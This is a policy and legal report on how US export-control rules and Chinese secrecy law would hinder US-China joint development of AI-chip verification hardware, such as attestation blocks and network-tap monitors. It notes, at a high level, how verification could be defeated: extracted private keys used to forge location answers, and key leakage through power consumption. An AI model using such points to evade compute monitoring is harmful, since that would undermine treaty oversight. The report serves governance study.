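# Export-control and secrecy law as barriers to developing AI verification chips jointly with China

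## What a joint verification-chip project would have to exchange

A verification feature is a hardware or firmware function that produces evidence about how an AI chip is used, where it is, or whether anyone has tampered with it. Researchers have proposed that countries use such features to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI, much as inspectors' equipment supports nuclear treaties. The United States and China would be the central parties to most such agreements, and each has reason to doubt a feature that the other built alone. American and Chinese engineers could address these doubts by designing the feature together.

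US and Chinese laws both restrict joint work on verification chips. The main US rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Separate US rules cover military technology and classified information. China has its own laws on cryptography, technology exports, data and state secrets. How much each law restricts the project depends on what the engineers exchange, which in turn depends on the device they are building.

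### What an agreement would need checked

Suppose two governments agree that every frontier AI model must pass a test for dangerous weapons knowledge before release. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of such a rule into two parts. The first is to confirm that the developer produced the model in the way it claims and that the test results are real. The second is to look for undeclared work, either in known data centres or in secret ones. The paper considers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for months, which excludes small users.

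*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to check how the chips in a known data centre were used. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier tests the registry, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified entries account for 7 million of them, the operator has to show that a forbidden training run would need more than the remaining 200,000.

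Verification features supply the evidence for such sums. The basic one is attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs. The verifier sends the chip a new random number each time, so the operator can't replay an old answer. The chip combines that number with a digest (a short mathematical fingerprint) of its software and signs the result with a private key that should never leave the chip. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the digest with that of the approved software. Baker and colleagues note that some verification features are already common because they also help with ordinary cybersecurity.

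Attestation shows which software the chip runs. A workload log records what the chip did with that software over time, and the verifier can spot-check the log by re-running a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, already counts operations, memory accesses and network traffic, which could supply some of the data for such a log. But the counters are there for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so the paper rates them the weakest option against a determined adversary.

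To check a chip's location, servers at known places send it a challenge and measure how long the signed answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within one millisecond came from at most 150 kilometres away. Scher and Thiergart explain that the private key is again the weak point, because anyone who extracts it can load it into another machine and have that machine answer from wherever the chip is supposed to be.

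Nearly every proposal includes tamper detection, such as an enclosure that destroys the chip when its sensors detect an intrusion. Ansari argues that designers should aim for hardware that reliably shows tampering, because expecting hardware to resist every attack by a state is unrealistic.

Network monitoring works from outside the chip. Training a leading model requires very fast communication among many chips (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*), so the traffic between them reveals a good deal about the work they are doing. A tap on the links copies that traffic, and a trusted computer compares it with what the operator declared.

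*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and four include both on-chip and off-chip verification. All of these measures apply only to chips already under monitoring, so they would not find a hidden data centre. To find one, states would need satellites, informants and sales records, and satellites may miss a facility that draws less than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-class chips. The paper assesses only technical feasibility and does not cover legal barriers.

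Most of the hardware also still has to be developed. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for readiness and found that those a treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering of computation, are the least mature. One estimate that Ansari cites is that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one add-on device, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and fit to existing chips. On either estimate, a joint project would involve years of research, in which the partners would exchange drafts, results of failed tests and incomplete explanations. Export law covers these exchanges as well as finished products.

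### Why one side's design may not satisfy the other

If China builds the chip feature that monitors Chinese data centres, American officials will worry that its makers kept a way to falsify the logs. If an American company builds it, Chinese officials will worry that it leaks their models or lets someone in Washington switch off their chips.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American cryptographic standards, the DES cipher and the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. They expect such weaknesses to be even harder to spot in physical defences, because the science of tamper-proofing is less settled than cryptography.

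Aarne and Petrie write about flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, a proposal to put a separate "guarantee processor" alongside the AI chip in a secure enclosure. They see three ways for rival states to arrive at a device they both trust:

- Experts from both sides vet an existing design. This looks cheap and fast, and open-source security projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra offer a starting point. Commercial designs usually assume weaker attackers, though, and reviewers may miss a well-hidden flaw in a finished product.
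- Engineers from both sides create a new design together and justify each choice to one another. A choice that nobody can justify on technical grounds stands out, so a deliberate weakness is much harder to slip in.
- Each side builds its own version of the critical part. All data passes through two processors, one from each bloc, and the device locks if their outputs differ. The mechanism that compares the outputs still needs an enclosure that both sides trust, perhaps several enclosures nested inside each other.

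Aarne and Petrie would combine these approaches. They think that experts can check firmware and a chip's logical design after the fact, and that the case for new joint work is strongest for the physical enclosure. This would make the joint project much smaller, but it assumes that someone can confirm that a manufactured chip matches its published design. Baker and colleagues list that check, which compares a scan of the silicon with the design source, among the problems still to solve.

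How much the two sides would have to exchange depends on how they develop the chips. If they build two processors separately, they need to share a specification and some test results. Designing a new chip together would require engineers on each side to share almost all their relevant knowledge with the other.

Joint inspection continues after the design is finished, since a factory could secretly alter a sound design. Aarne and Petrie propose placing inspectors from each bloc inside the factories and physically examining a random sample of devices closely. If inspectors examine a share *p* of the output and an attacker has slipped in *n* altered devices, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If they examine one device in a thousand and 1,000 devices have been altered, the chance is about 63 per cent. The inspectors need a device's design files to examine it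 this way.

### Two designs and six exchanges

This report uses two example designs to make the legal questions concrete. Design A is a logging and attestation block built into the AI chip. Design B is a separate monitoring device, made with older-generation parts, that attaches to an AI server's network links. They correspond roughly to on-chip security features and off-chip network taps, the first two of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe.

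Design A gives the clearest view of what a chip does, but the owner may have to replace chips that lack a secure version of it, and the verifier has to trust the chip's supplier. The block can be tiny. Ansari describes one proposal for security circuits of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, and 10,000 copies would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. But engineers still have to fit the block into one of the most advanced chips in the world, and it's hard to do that without learning something about the rest of the chip.

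Design B avoids much of this. Operators could add it to servers they already own, and both sides could take a unit apart without opening the AI chip. But it captures less information, and Baker and colleagues think the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip. The example uses older parts because US chip controls rely largely on performance thresholds, so how advanced a component is affects its classification.

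A joint team working on either design would make six kinds of exchange:

1. *Written specification.* The American team sends a document that sets out the signing protocol: what the device signs, in what order, and how it uses the verifier's random number.
2. *Cryptographic code.* The Chinese team sends back source code for the firmware routine that signs each log entry with the device's private key.
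3. *Circuit design files.* One team shares the layout file from which a factory makes the chip, with the position of every shape on the silicon. The other team needs it to look for hidden circuits.
4. *Prototype hardware.* A laboratory in California ships twenty Design B units to a laboratory in Shanghai, whose staff will cut some of them open.
5. *Engineers working together.* At a joint workshop a Chinese engineer asks how the enclosure's sensors respond to a very fine drill, and an American colleague answers from memory. No document changes hands.
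6. *Reports of flaws found in testing.* The Shanghai laboratory reports that the private key leaks through small changes in power consumption while the device signs. The designers can't repair the device without this report, and an attacker could use it to forge the device's answers.

The same exchange can be much more sensitive for one design than for the other. For example, sharing a layout file for Design B reveals a monitoring device, whereas sharing one for Design A may reveal part of a leading AI chip.

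### Where the official talks stand

The American and Chinese governments now talk about AI regularly. On 24 September 2026, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue within their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November. The two official texts, shown side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House version uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "Super Intelligence (SI)".

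The US and China have committed to little. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Stan also quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". His position is a difficulty for jointly run verification, which would need a shared body or at least shared procedures.

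*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports on a speech that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave on 10 November, before the leaders met again. He expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, a report by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi called more generally for coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the report contains no military pledge (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Neither government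 has explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and neither account of the meeting mentions whether the dialogue's November round took place.

None of these American or Chinese statements refers to joint work on verification hardware, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres.

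### What ordinary law asks of the engineers

The talks have produced no announced exemption for verification work, so a team starting Design B now would be subject to ordinary export and secrecy law. Three features of that law matter for all six exchanges.

Of the six exchanges, only the prototypes have to go through customs, but export law covers information as well as goods. The EAR defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. An American engineer who emails a layout file to Shanghai has therefore made an export, and explaining the file to a Chinese colleague may also count as one. China's Export Control Law likewise covers technical data related to the items it controls.

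Under a licence requirement, an exporter must apply to the government, which may approve the export, attach conditions or refuse. Bessent, for example, described Nvidia's H200 in November as the most advanced chip that China could buy with licences, so a chip that requires a US licence can still be sold lawfully to China. For some items and customers, though, officials refuse licences as a matter of policy, and the requirement then works much like a ban. A project that depends on licences also depends on licensing policy remaining stable for the years the research takes.

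Finally, the two countries' laws apply at once, and permission under one does not count as permission under the other. An American licence for the layout file, for example, would not allow the Chinese team to send back its report of the leaking key. The requirements can also conflict. BIS might license the twenty prototypes on condition that the Shanghai laboratory reports how it uses them, and the laboratory might then need Chinese approval to send those reports out of China.

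## How US export rules classify a verification feature

Under the EAR, an American engineer who wants to send something to a Chinese partner must determine whether the item is subject to the regulations, which Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) it has, why the US government controls items with that number, and whether that reason creates a licence requirement for China. For a verification feature, the answers depend mostly on whether it comes with a powerful AI chip and whether it encrypts data or only signs it.

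In 3A090, the ECCN for AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for hardware. A D in place of the A means software and an E means technology, so 3E001 covers the know-how for developing or producing electronics. Category 4 is computers, and Category 5 includes information security. Each entry lists its reasons for control. National security and regional stability controls generally create a licence requirement for China, while anti-terrorism controls alone generally do not. Items that fit no entry are labelled EAR99 and can usually be exported to China without a licence, unless a separate rule restricts the recipient or the use.

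Exporters normally classify their own items, but they can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a ruling. A verification team would need several rulings, because the regulations have no entry for verification features. BIS doesn't normally publish the classifications it issues to companies, so there is little public precedent.

### What is subject to the EAR

Under the broadest rules in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover everything in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is now. If the Chinese team in a joint project emails its firmware code to California, the copy there comes under US jurisdiction even though no American wrote any of it, and sending back a corrected version is an export.

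The regulations do not apply to published material or "non-proprietary system descriptions", among other information. They probably would not apply to a general account of how Design B connects to a server, provided it contained no trade secrets.

Foreign-made goods can also become subject to the EAR because of their American content. For goods going to China, this usually happens when American content that would need a licence for China makes up more than 25 per cent of the item's value. If a laboratory in Japan built Design B units worth $2,000 each, using $400 of such content, the share would be 20 per cent and this rule would not apply. American encryption parts qualify for the 25 per cent limit only if they meet extra conditions.

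Encryption technology has no minimum threshold for American content. If Chinese engineers develop an encryption design that incorporates any American technology from entry 5E002, their design technology is subject to the EAR. The partners in a joint design therefore can't avoid the EAR by keeping the American share small.

Remote access is a partial exception. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, describes BIS's long-held position that a foreign user who runs software on an American server does not receive an export, provided the user cannot download the software and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. This exception may not cover a joint team that puts its chip-design tools on a server in California and lets engineers in Shanghai log in, because the engineers would see the design on their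 screens, and the design itself may be controlled technology.

### The AI-chip thresholds

Entry 3A090 covers chips by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number. The exporter applies the formula to each number format the chip supports, excluding any speed gained by skipping zeros, and takes the highest result.

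The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon with modern non-planar transistors. According to the law firm Willkie, BIS added this measure to stop chipmakers from packing computing power into smaller chips and linking them together. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) created the two current tiers, and a chip falls into a tier if it meets either of that tier's conditions.

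| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Chips that nobody designed or marketed for data centres are outside both tiers unless their TPP is at least 4,800.

Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Dividing by its area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of about 19.4. The H100 therefore falls under 3A090.a, with more than three times the TPP required. The H200 has the same TPP. BIS can license it for China because a January 2026 Federal Register rule opened individual review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes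 per second.

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to stay under the thresholds. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it falls outside both tiers. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence anyway. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a particular company by letter, so a team that put a verification feature into a chip just below the thresholds could face one too.

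### Security features on a powerful chip

An AI chip with encryption hardware is also an information-security product. Under the first AI-chip rules, mass-market security products that exceeded the AI-chip limits needed a licence for China but kept the licence exceptions of their own control-list entry, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

In 2023 BIS added ".z" paragraphs to nine ECCNs. They cover items that belong in a security or computing entry but also meet the AI-chip thresholds, such as encryption hardware (5A002.z) and computers (4A003.z). Section 742.6 of the EAR (eCFR, *Regional stability*) requires a licence to export these items to China, as it does for 3A090 chips. An exporter therefore can't avoid the AI-chip controls by presenting a chip as a security product.

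Three entries cover the related technology:

- 3E001 covers technology for electronics, including 3A090 chips.
- 4E001 covers technology for computers, including servers that contain those chips.
- 5E002 covers technology for information-security items.

Technology for 3A090 chips and .z items also needs a licence for China, although § 742.6 exempts releases to foreign nationals inside the United States ("deemed exports"). The controls start early in a project because the EAR define "development" as every stage before mass production, including design concepts, layouts and prototype testing.

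These entries cover only technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that puts an item on the control list, which for a 3A090 chip is its processing performance. An explanation of how the H100 reaches a TPP of 15,832 is clearly 3E001 technology, but an explanation of how a small block on the same chip signs log entries probably isn't, because the chip would be just as fast without the block. Most of the joint work that could lawfully be done on Design A depends on this reading, and a team would be unwise to rely on it without a ruling from BIS.

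### Encryption and License Exception ENC

Entry 5A002 covers hardware that uses cryptography to keep data confidential, if the keys exceed a certain length (56 bits for symmetric ciphers). It excludes cryptography used for authentication, digital signatures and data integrity. Attestation consists of these excluded functions, so a module that only signs should fall outside 5A002.

A practical device may also need encryption, because workload logs can reveal an operator's trade secrets and Design B copies network traffic that may include parts of a model. If the module encrypts this data with a modern cipher such as AES, it falls under 5A002, which is controlled for national security reasons, so exporting it to China requires a licence or an exception. The more lenient entry 5A992 covers mass-market encryption products that anyone can buy, such as home routers, so a specialised verification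 device is unlikely to qualify.

License Exception ENC allows exporters to send many encryption items to China without applying for a licence. Its conditions depend on the item:

- *Ordinary encryption products.* The exporter classifies them itself and reports to BIS once a year.
- *Chips, cryptographic modules and software libraries.* The exporter files a classification request and can ship 30 days later.
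- *Unpublished source code and products customised for governments.* The exporter also files a request and waits 30 days, but can then send them only to non-government recipients in China.
- *Technology under 5E002.* ENC does not cover exports to China, except to an American company's own subsidiary there.

Under ENC, the California laboratory could send a private Shanghai laboratory an encryption module and even its source code. Because of the last condition, it would still need a licence to send the engineering notes on how to develop the module.

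Whether the exporter can use ENC could also depend on who owns the Shanghai laboratory. ENC's definition of a "government end user" includes government research institutes and international governmental organisations. If BIS regarded Design B as customised for governments, the exporter could not use ENC to supply a Chinese state laboratory or a future inspection body run by both governments.

ENC alone also does not authorise exports to China of items that meet the AI-chip thresholds, so the same encryption module could be exported under ENC as part of Design B but need a licence as part of Design A. The EAR allow only a few licence exceptions for 3A090 and .z items. In 2022, ArentFox Schiff listed three for the AI-chip entries, covering replacement parts, certain government shipments, and some basic technology and software. BIS has since added exceptions for some less powerful chips.

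### Classifying Design A

The finished chip is easy to classify. If it performs like an H100, it falls under 3A090.a or a .z entry, and a server that contains it falls under 4A090 or another .z entry. All of these need a licence for export to China, with or without the verification block.

Engineers could manufacture the verification block separately as a small test chip with no AI processors, and its TPP would be close to zero. If it only signs, it would probably be EAR99 or fall under 3A991, an entry for general-purpose chips with only anti-terrorism controls. Either way, the list-based controls would not require the American team to get a licence to send it to China. The two sides could then test the signing circuits together before anyone fitted them into an AI chip.

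A verification block is harder to classify when its design files also describe the chip around it. To record what the chip is doing, the block has to read counters inside the chip, and a full account of where these counters sit and what they measure reveals part of the chip's internal design. A layout file for the whole chip is 3E001 technology, while a file for only the block and its connections might not be. BIS would have to decide how much of the surrounding chip the smaller file reveals.

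Three further controls apply to the methods the engineers would use:

- Transistors: § 742.6 separately restricts technology for chips with gate-all-around transistors, the structure used in the newest manufacturing processes (entry 3E905).
- Design software: the January 2025 chip rule in the Federal Register (2025) covers software for combining several pieces of silicon in one package, if it handles both their arrangement and the joint design of silicon and package (3D992.b). It needs a licence for China. A team would probably use such software to place a separate verification processor beside an AI chip.
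- Inspection tools: § 742.6 lists software that extracts a chip's layout data (3D907) among the items that need a licence for every destination. Engineers need such software to check that a finished chip matches its published design.

The last of these complicates verification. Both countries would want to inspect chips in their own laboratories, but an American team could not simply give its inspection software to the Chinese side. This control applies whether the chip under inspection is an advanced AI chip or a simple monitoring device.

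### Classifying Design B

A finished device normally receives one classification, and its ordinary parts don't need separate licences. If Design B only signs its records, it is probably EAR99 or under an entry with only anti-terrorism controls. If it encrypts them, it falls under 5A002 and may qualify for Licence Exception ENC. Its processors stay below the AI-chip thresholds if each has a total processing performance (TPP) under 1,600, equivalent to 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A monitoring device that compares traffic with declarations shouldn't need that much processing power, though one that re-ran AI workloads itself might.

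During joint development, the laboratories would also exchange loose chips, circuit boards and spare parts, each of which needs its own classification. The chip that reads the network traffic is the most likely to cause a problem. Prototype builders often use field-programmable chips, whose circuits they can reconfigure after manufacture. Entry 3A001 covers these chips if their serial links can carry a total of 500 gigabits per second or more in one direction, and covered chips need a licence for export to China. A 400-gigabit network link carries 400 gigabits per second each way, so a tap that copies both directions has to receive 800, which is above the threshold. Choosing older parts doesn't solve the problem, because manufacturers have sold programmable chips this fast for about a decade. Using two slower chips, one for each direction of traffic, could solve it.

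The enclosure raises fewer difficulties because ordinary tamper sensors have no entry of their own. But entry 5A003 covers communications cables that detect intrusion, as well as equipment specially shielded against electronic emissions that could reveal information. Designers might want the cables to stop an operator from routing traffic around the tap, and the shielding to stop the private key from leaking.

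The Shanghai laboratory might be free to test Design B on one server, but installing it in a large Chinese AI cluster could require a licence. The EAR restrict many kinds of electronics for use in a "supercomputer" in China, including most items under 5A002 and 3A991. The definition covers any system with at least 100 petaflops (100 thousand trillion operations per second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 3,000 H100s would reach either threshold. The restrictions, which BIS extends to some foreign-made items, cover items used to operate, install or maintain such a system. A monitoring device attached to a large Chinese AI cluster would probably be covered.

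The table applies these classifications to what the American team would send to China. An asterisk marks an interpretation that BIS would need to confirm. "No licence" applies only if no separate rule restricts the recipient or the use.

| Exchange | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | No licence if it covers only signing\*; licence if it explains how the AI chip achieves its performance | No licence if it covers only signing\*; licence if it explains how to develop the encryption |
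| Cryptographic code | No licence for signing code\*; licence for encryption code that meets a .z entry | No licence for signing code\*; ENC for unpublished encryption code, to non-government recipients |
| Circuit design files | Licence for the whole chip; none for the block alone\* | No licence if the device only signs\*; licence for encryption circuits |
| Prototype hardware | Licence for the chip; none for a test chip with only the signing block\* | No licence or ENC for the device\*; licence for fast programmable chips sent separately |
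| Engineers working together | Depends on what they explain, as for specifications and design files | Same |
| Reports of flaws found in testing | No licence if the report concerns only the signing block\*; licence if it reveals how the AI chip achieves its performance | No licence if the report concerns only signing\*; licence if it contains encryption technology |

### When the design comes from China

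Work done outside the United States can still fall under US law. Under § 734.9(h), the advanced-computing foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it meets three conditions.

An item must meet three conditions to fall under the rule. First, it must be a 3A090 chip, a computer containing one, related 3E001 or 4E001 technology, or hardware in one of the listed .z entries. Second, it must be the direct product of American technology or software in certain ECCNs, or come from a factory where an essential piece of equipment, which can be testing equipment, is such a product. Third, the exporter must know that the item is going to a place within the rule's geographical scope, which is now the whole world.

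The second condition is easy to meet, because advanced chip factories rely heavily on American equipment and most chip designers use American software. If a Chinese company designed an AI chip containing Design A and a Taiwanese factory made it, the chip would almost certainly be subject to the EAR. The rule would not normally apply to Design B, because it isn't an AI chip and doesn't fall under any .z entry. Other foreign direct product rules might still apply to it, including those for companies on the Entity List.

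Section 742.6(a)(6)(ii) goes further and can require a US licence for Chinese technology to leave China. It applies when all of the following are true:

1. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, developed the technology.
2. The technology is for producing an AI chip or a related .z item.
3. It is the direct product of software that is subject to the EAR.
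4. Someone is sending it out of China to a country outside two groups of US partners, Country Groups A:5 and A:6.

A typical example is a layout file that a Chinese company made with American design software. Sending it to a factory in Malaysia would need a US licence. Sending it to South Korea or Taiwan would not need one under this paragraph, because both are in the exempt groups, but chips made from the file would still be subject to the foreign direct product rule.

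The paragraph is less clear about a file that the Chinese team sends to its American partners. The United States is in neither exempt group, but the EAR generally control exports from it and shipments between foreign countries, so an import into California probably needs no US licence, although BIS would have to confirm this. Once in California, the file is subject to the EAR like anything else there. If the Americans corrected a flaw in the layout, they would need a licence to return the file to the company that designed it.

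### The November 2026 rule

The most recent changes took effect on 19 November 2026 under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to a BIS press release (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so some details may change.

The largest change is a licence requirement for AI chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely. It applies when an exporter knows that a data centre, in any country, will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS set the threshold at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 758 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres that share work over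 a network are counted together, and that the requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it receives the chips. Data centres that already served them above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops, are exempt.

This control has little effect on small design projects. A test bench with 64 H100s has a combined TPP of about one million, well below the threshold. The control matters more for checking compliance with an agreement. The two governments might, for example, set up a trusted data centre in a third country to re-run samples of declared work. If a Chinese company used more than 758 H100s' worth of its computing power, the chips there would need a US licence. The rule exempts recommendation systems but not verification.

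The rule also adds a licence requirement for AI chips and related technology going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries too high. The requirement does not apply to companies with US headquarters or a US parent if the exporter meets reporting conditions. An independent joint laboratory in Singapore, which might otherwise be a convenient neutral site, would now need a licence to receive Design A chips or their layout files. Design B could still go there without a licence if it stays outside the AI-chip entries.

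Companies that manufacture or package chips face a stricter rule. Since January 2025, they have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a data-centre AI chip under 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise. The presumption covers logic chips made with 16/14-nanometre or smaller processes, and any with non-planar transistors, however little computing they do. An April notice from BIS (2026) lists three ways to overcome the presumption, which involve approved chip designers, authorised chip designers or approved packaging companies. The November rule narrows these options for designers that are located in, or have a parent company from, places where AI chips need a licence.

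A small monitoring processor could therefore face AI-chip controls just because of the process used to make it. If a Chinese partner designed Design B's processor for a 7-nanometre process, a Taiwanese factory would have to presume that it was an AI chip, and the partner would have fewer ways to prove otherwise. The presumption would not arise with a 28-nanometre process that uses flat, "planar" transistors. For Design B, this is a stronger legal reason to use older manufacturing than the performance thresholds, which such a small processor would never approach.

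The rule also formally repeals most of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide but was never enforced. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule. The repeal leaves the controls on chip design for China in place, but it removes 4E091, the separate EAR entry for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced AI models. Verifiers need access to such weights to re-run a sample of declared training.

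## Rules on the engineers themselves: deemed exports and US persons

The classifications above also apply to what engineers show and tell one another. Under the EAR, an American who explains a controlled design to a Chinese colleague in California may need a licence, just as if they had emailed the explanation to Shanghai. A separate rule restricts what Americans may do for Chinese chip factories, even when no American goods or information are involved.

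### When a conversation is an export

Under BIS's *Part 734*, people "release" technology or source code when they discuss it with a foreign person, in speech or in writing, or let a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals it (§ 734.15). A foreign visitor may receive technology by watching an engineer open a Design B unit and trace its circuits, but not by walking past a closed unit.

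A release to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country (§ 734.13). If the release happens abroad and the person comes from a third country, it is a "deemed reexport" (§ 734.14).

Deemed-export rules assign a foreign person to the country where they most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. A Canadian who later became a permanent resident of Hong Kong counts as Chinese, because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. US citizens, green-card holders and people with asylum in the United States are not foreign persons, so telling them something there is not an export.

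Many deemed exports need no licence. If an American at a workshop in California answers a Chinese engineer's question about the enclosure's tamper sensors, the answer is a deemed export to China. But such sensors have no control-list entry of their own, so the answer is probably classified as EAR99, and the American can give it without a licence.

The deemed-export rule covers source code, the text that programmers write, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. Source code shows how a program works, while a user can run object code without learning that. So a Chinese engineer in California is allowed to run a controlled program even if she is not allowed to read its source code. Sending the same object code to Shanghai would still be an ordinary export.

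Encryption software has its own definition of "export" (§ 734.17), which covers transfers out of the United States and transfers to a foreign country's embassy or affiliate within it. Showing encryption source code to a Chinese engineer in California is therefore not normally an export, although a representative of a Chinese state laboratory might count as an affiliate. But an explanation of how to develop the encryption can be 5E002 technology, which is subject to the ordinary deemed-export rule.

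The team could also keep its files in encrypted storage. Under § 734.18, sending or storing unclassified technology is not an export if the technology is end-to-end encrypted to an approved standard and is not intentionally stored in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The team could therefore store the encrypted Design A files on a server in Switzerland. But giving a Chinese engineer the password, knowing that she will open the files, requires authorisation comparable to that for sending her the files.

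### The exemption for AI-chip technology

In the June 2026 version of eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, paragraph (a)(6)(iv) exempts deemed exports and deemed reexports from the regional stability controls on AI-chip technology. An American company can therefore show a Chinese employee in California the layout of an H100-class chip without a licence under those controls.

Without the exemption, American chip companies could need a licence for every Chinese national on their design teams. BIS has considered narrowing the exemption. In 2023 the agency invited comments on how the chip controls should apply to deemed exports, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

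The November 2026 rule changed the paragraph just before the exemption. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists the provisions that BIS removed, including the worldwide licence requirement in (a)(6)(iii)(A), which BIS replaced with requirements for particular destinations. The exemption is not on his list or among the main changes that Morrison Foerster set out, so it has probably survived, but these summaries don't confirm it. Because the exemption works by reference to paragraphs (i) to (iii), a team should check in the current regulations that paragraph (iv) is still there and that it covers the rewritten requirements.

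### What remains controlled

The exemption removes only the regional stability requirement. BIS's *Part 742* explains that BIS can control an item for several reasons and grants a licence only if the application meets the licensing policy for each reason. Technology that BIS also controls for national security still needs a licence before anyone shares it with a Chinese national in California.

Encryption is the most important example for verification work. Notes on how to develop Design B's encryption module and notes on the encryption hardware in an AI chip are both 5E002 technology, which BIS controls for national security. An AI chip in a .z entry can also keep the national security controls of its original entry, so a team can't assume that the exemption covers everything about the chip.

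BIS also controls the technology for making the fast programmable chips that a Design B prototype might use. This should cause little trouble, since the engineers need to know how to program these chips, not how to manufacture them.

A stricter rule covers technology for developing or producing chips with gate-all-around transistors, which falls under 3E905 and needs a licence for every destination. The EAR exempt many deemed exports of this technology, but not those to people whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in China or certain other countries. The H100 uses an older transistor structure, so the restriction would not affect a version of Design A built into that chip. It could affect a version built into a chip made with the newest processes, if the engineers had to discuss how the transistors are made.

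The same exclusion of Chinese nationals applies to two kinds of technology for inspecting chips:

- *Layout-extraction software (3D907).* A Chinese inspector in California could run the compiled program, because object code is outside the deemed-export rule, but would need a licence to read its source code. The layout that the program recovers may itself be controlled technology.
- *Certain scanning electron microscopes (3E901).* The control covers the know-how behind the microscopes. Looking at a chip through one does not normally reveal how to build it.

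An exemption for some existing staff generally lets a Chinese national who was already working for an affected company on 6 September 2024 continue to receive the inspection technology, including later versions. The exemption does not cover gate-all-around technology for Chinese nationals, for which the EAR refer companies to a separate general licence.

### Employees and outside collaborators

The definition of a deemed export depends on the recipient's nationality. Showing a file in California to a Chinese national is a deemed export to China, whether she is an engineer at Nvidia or a visitor from a Shanghai laboratory. In practice, though, the Nvidia engineer can be shown much more.

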